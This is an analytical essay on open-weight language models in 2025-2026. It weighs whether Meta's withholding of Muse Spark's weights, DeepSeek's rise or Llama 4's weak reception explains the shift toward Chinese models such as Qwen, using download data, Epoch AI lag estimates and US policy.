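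*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) measures the use of language models in scientific research. Dunivin searched 21 million papers published up to June 2026 for model names, and trained software to tell papers that used a model from those that only mentioned it. Among papers that used a single family of models, Llama's share fell from 12.0% in 2025 to 8.6% in the first half of 2026, while Qwen's reached 22.0%.

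Much of this shift happened in China. After adjusting for differences such as research field, Dunivin estimates that 37.1% of the 2026 papers with authors at Chinese institutions used a Chinese open-weight model, compared with 9.2% of papers with no visible link to China. In the second group, 18.5% used an open-weight model from elsewhere, twice the share that used a Chinese one. Researchers outside China had not generally switched to Qwen, though download totals might suggest they had.

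### Separating Meta's retreat from DeepSeek's rise

The order of events matters because Meta's retreat can't have caused anything that happened before it. The figures for use and quality in this table come from Lambert and Brand.

| Date | What Meta did | What happened to open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Had released Llama 3.1 the month before | Meta's share of new derived models peaks at 44% |
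| September 2024 | | Alibaba releases Qwen 2.5, and its share of derived models begins to climb |
| December 2024 | | DeepSeek-V3 overtakes the best American open model on Chatbot Arena |
| January 2025 | | DeepSeek releases R1. Llama's share of open-model use on OpenRouter peaks at 37.4% |
| April 2025 | Releases Llama 4 | Alibaba releases Qwen 3 |
| July 2025 | Zuckerberg promises to be "careful" | Total downloads of Chinese models pass those of American ones |
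| August 2025 | | Llama's recorded share on OpenRouter reaches zero |
| April 2026 | Launches Muse Spark without weights | |

OpenRouter supplied figures for just its ten most used open models each month, so the zero means only that no Llama model was among them. Longpre and colleagues decided against using OpenRouter's data because its users and models are unrepresentative. Still, Llama had lost most of its position on OpenRouter before Zuckerberg wrote his memo.

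The memo itself seems to have driven few developers away from Llama. Meta's share of new derived models stayed at about 10% from May 2025 to March 2026. If developers had read the memo as a warning and abandoned Llama, that share should have dropped in the autumn.

Llama 4 is a better explanation for the decline. In Lambert and Brand's lists of the ten most downloaded models in each size class, every generation from Llama 2 to Llama 3.3 appears at least once, but no Llama 4 model does. Meta then released no successor with open weights for 16 months. Hugging Face reports that interest in an open model lasts about six weeks on average, and that organisations that stop improving their models soon lose users to those that continue.

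DeepSeek also led other Chinese companies to release more models openly, and this did not depend on Meta closing any of its own. Baidu published nothing on Hugging Face in 2024 but more than 100 models or other items in 2025, after R1 became famous. ByteDance and Tencent increased their releases eight or nine times over. Some of this growth may also have had political causes, since *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) connects the growth of Chinese open models with American efforts to hold back Chinese technology.

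The download studies can't show what effect closing Muse Spark had. Lambert and Brand's series ends the month before the launch, and most papers published by June 2026 must describe work that began earlier. These studies mainly measure what happened when Meta's open models stopped being good, a year before Meta stopped openly releasing its flagship.

### How far open models trail closed ones

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It measured the lag for each day up to 28 May by taking the open model with the highest combined score and counting back to the last date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better.

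For example, the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 on 18 November 2025, so on the raw scores Kimi was at least five months behind. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI's main method uses a looser test. It recalculates the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counts an open model as having caught up if it wins in at least 5% of the recalculations. If Epoch AI required a higher score outright, the average lag would be six months.

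The average difference in score was 8 points, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. The increase is small, and the second period covers only five months, so it would be rash to attribute it to Meta.

The same figures give a rough idea of what Meta withheld. Muse Spark scored 155.1, compared with 149.9 for GLM-5.1, an open model released the day before it, and 157.7 for OpenAI's closed GPT-5.4 Pro. If Meta had published the weights, the best open model would have been American and about 3 points behind GPT-5.4 Pro instead of 8. The margins of error are wide, though, and Kimi K2.6, which beat Muse Spark on most benchmarks, came out 12 days later, so the advantage might have been brief.

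A four-month lag means that open models are now as good as closed models were four months ago, not that they will match today's best closed model in four months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that the open GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index in June, as GPT-5.4 had 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 was already at 60. When closed models improve quickly, open models can be only a few months behind and still be much less capable.

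The lag also depends on the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for hacking in October 2026. *How far behind are open models* argues that public benchmarks understate the gap, which is almost twice as large on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't practise on. However, some testers run open models through outside hosts that may degrade them, which would exaggerate the gap. Epoch AI also can't include models that closed developers haven't released.

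The lag also doesn't indicate when a model becomes good enough for a particular job. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work (surely an exaggeration), but that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks businesses pay Anthropic for. A company that needs one of these tasks done may not care that a closed model can do harder ones.

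### What the US government wanted

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, a week before Zuckerberg's memo. The plan said open models help start-ups, researchers and organisations with sensitive data. It also said they could become global standards, which gave America a strategic interest in having the leading ones. It left the choice between open and closed release to developers, but said the government would make computing power easier for academics and start-ups to get and encourage small businesses to adopt open models.

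The government's plan strongly endorsed open release but offered Meta very little. Meta didn't need help getting computing power, and it lost nothing under the plan by closing a model. Within days of the endorsement, Meta became more guarded about open release, so government approval evidently wasn't enough to keep its flagship model open.

A year later, in his August 2026 essay, Zuckerberg argued that American policy was holding open models back. He wrote that American developers were at a disadvantage to Chinese ones, including in the data they could train on, and that removing such obstacles would work better than restricting foreign models. Nolan quotes him as writing, "Our goal should be for American open source models to be the best globally." eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* (2026) adds that he wanted fewer barriers to distillation and defended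 a right to "learn from anything you can observe".

Zuckerberg's argument has merit if Chinese developers can freely train on books, websites and rival models' answers that American companies have to avoid. By contrast, Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reports that his rivals OpenAI and Anthropic had asked the government for help against large-scale distillation.

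OpenAI, Anthropic and Google work under the same American data rules as Meta, and their closed models lead the field, so those rules can't be the main reason American open models fell behind. The rules also don't explain Meta's retreat, since it had already trained Muse Spark and no American rule is known to have stopped it from publishing the weights. Meta's position on distillation is new, since its Llama 2 licence restricted the practice.

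The policy debate has not become a fight over banning open weights. According to eWeek, Anthropic says it doesn't support a ban but wants stronger safety testing for more capable releases. Abroad, some governments fund open models to avoid depending on foreign suppliers. South Korea named five organisations in 2025 to build competitive domestic models, and in February 2026 three Korean models were trending on Hugging Face at the same time.

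### Did Meta make withholding respectable?

Before 2025, anyone who argued that powerful weights were too dangerous to publish had to explain why Meta kept publishing them. Zuckerberg was the best-known defender of open release and had the most to lose by changing his mind. After he wrote about "novel safety concerns" and Wang later said that Muse Spark had raised alarms about biology, other developers could say that even Meta had found a model it shouldn't release. By autumn 2026, Moonshot, Mistral and Alibaba were describing how they had limited their models' ability to help attackers.

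But nobody seems to have followed Meta's precedent. Moonshot and Mistral still published their weights, and Alibaba doesn't appear to have given a reason for withholding Qwen4-Max. Meta had also weakened its example by waiting eight weeks to mention biology, and Zuckerberg then wrote a long essay against restricting AI.

Other events did more than Meta's retreat to raise concern about open weights. On 30 October 2026 Nathan Lambert, one of the most committed advocates of open models, published a post on Interconnects titled "Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?" He was responding to a run of serious software vulnerabilities that people had started calling "Black October", which would have raised the question whatever Meta had done with Muse Spark.

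### Did Meta hand open release to Chinese developers?

Chinese companies had already caught up, but Meta could have competed with them because it had the money, the computers and millions of users who knew Llama. It released no flagship weights between April 2025 and October 2026, and few other American companies tried to replace them with large open models of their own. theCUBE Research reports that in five of the first seven months of 2026, the largest American open release had fewer than 130 billion parameters. The largest Chinese release each month had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion.

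American open models were in demand when they were available. Lambert and Brand compare each model's downloads with those of the tenth most downloaded model in its size class at the same age. Six months after its release, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had about 20 times as many downloads as that benchmark, while DeepSeek V3.2 stayed below the benchmark for its class throughout. If OpenAI could attract so many users with a model much less capable than its flagship, Meta could probably have kept many of Llama's users.

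*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a staff paper for a US congressional commission, explains why lost users are hard to win back. When many people adopt a model, they improve it and build tools for it, which attracts more users. By this reasoning, Meta's absence did more harm the longer it lasted.

This reading is right about the absence but attributes too much of it to the decision to withhold weights. For the first 12 months Meta had no better model to release, open or closed. That decision accounts for at most the six months between Muse Spark and Muse Spark Open, by which time Qwen had been ahead of Llama for over half a year. Alarm about China had also started earlier. Lambert launched the ATOM Project, a campaign for American investment in open models, in August 2025. In Interconnects' *Towards American Truly Open Models*, he describes it as a response to the country's declining relevance compared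 with China.

### Is tiered release the new norm?

Under a tiered norm, people would expect a large developer to publish something useful but not its best model. Most of the big American companies fit this description. Google has released its Gemma models since February 2024 while keeping Gemini closed, OpenAI has released gpt-oss, and xAI has promised to release its old models. Meta had been the main exception, so once it adopted the same practice, critics could no longer point to a large American company that openly released its best model.

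The reaction to Muse Spark Open suggests that expectations have fallen. Lambert wrote "US open weights are back!", even though Meta had launched a much stronger closed model three days earlier. In July 2024, Meta openly released its best model. If it had kept a better one for paying customers then, developers would probably have written mostly about that.

Meta didn't invent this arrangement, and Moonshot, DeepSeek and Mistral don't follow it. Nvidia has also become a large supplier of open models, with more than 1,000 public repositories on Hugging Face as of June 2026, according to AI World. Nvidia sells chips, so it benefits when more people run models themselves and has less reason than Meta to hold back its best models.

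This reading fits the American companies best of the three. But it mostly describes what they do, and the expectation behind it may be too weak to call a norm. If it were a norm, a company that released nothing would suffer for it, and Anthropic, which publishes no flagship weights, doesn't seem to have suffered.

People may also settle for less openness than they realise. Longpre and colleagues found that models with available training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to about 39% in 2025. The Open Source Initiative warns in *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* that making a model public doesn't necessarily make it open in a meaningful way. If people come to judge openness by whether a company has released any weights, Meta can satisfy them with a small model under a restrictive licence.

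### Evidence that would tell the readings apart

If Meta made safety a respectable reason to withhold weights, other developers would probably start giving that reason and publishing test results to support it. Critics would also likely be gentler with a company that did so than with one that closed a model without explanation. Qwen4-Max would be a useful comparison because Alibaba reported no significant danger but still withheld the weights.

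Muse Spark Open, a competitive American model from a well-known company, offers a test of whether Meta's absence helped Chinese developers. If its share of new derived models rises well above Llama's 10% or so within a few months, many developers had been using Qwen for lack of an American alternative. If its share stays near 10%, they probably prefer Qwen or have built too much on it to switch. The restrictive licence makes the result harder to interpret, since some businesses will avoid the model whatever its quality.

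The best way to separate Meta's effect from DeepSeek's would be to look at organisations that refuse to use Chinese models, such as some government agencies and defence contractors, because they had no reason to leave Llama for DeepSeek or Qwen. Meta's lack of new open models is a likely cause of any moves they made to closed models between 2025 and 2026, but not of moves made before Llama 4 came out. None of the download studies identifies these organisations.

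Companies that now publish their flagship models are the informative cases for the tiered reading. Moonshot's planned share listing could bring in shareholders who ask why it gives its best model away. If Moonshot starts to hold that model back and its users accept an older one, tiered release will have spread beyond the companies that already preferred it.
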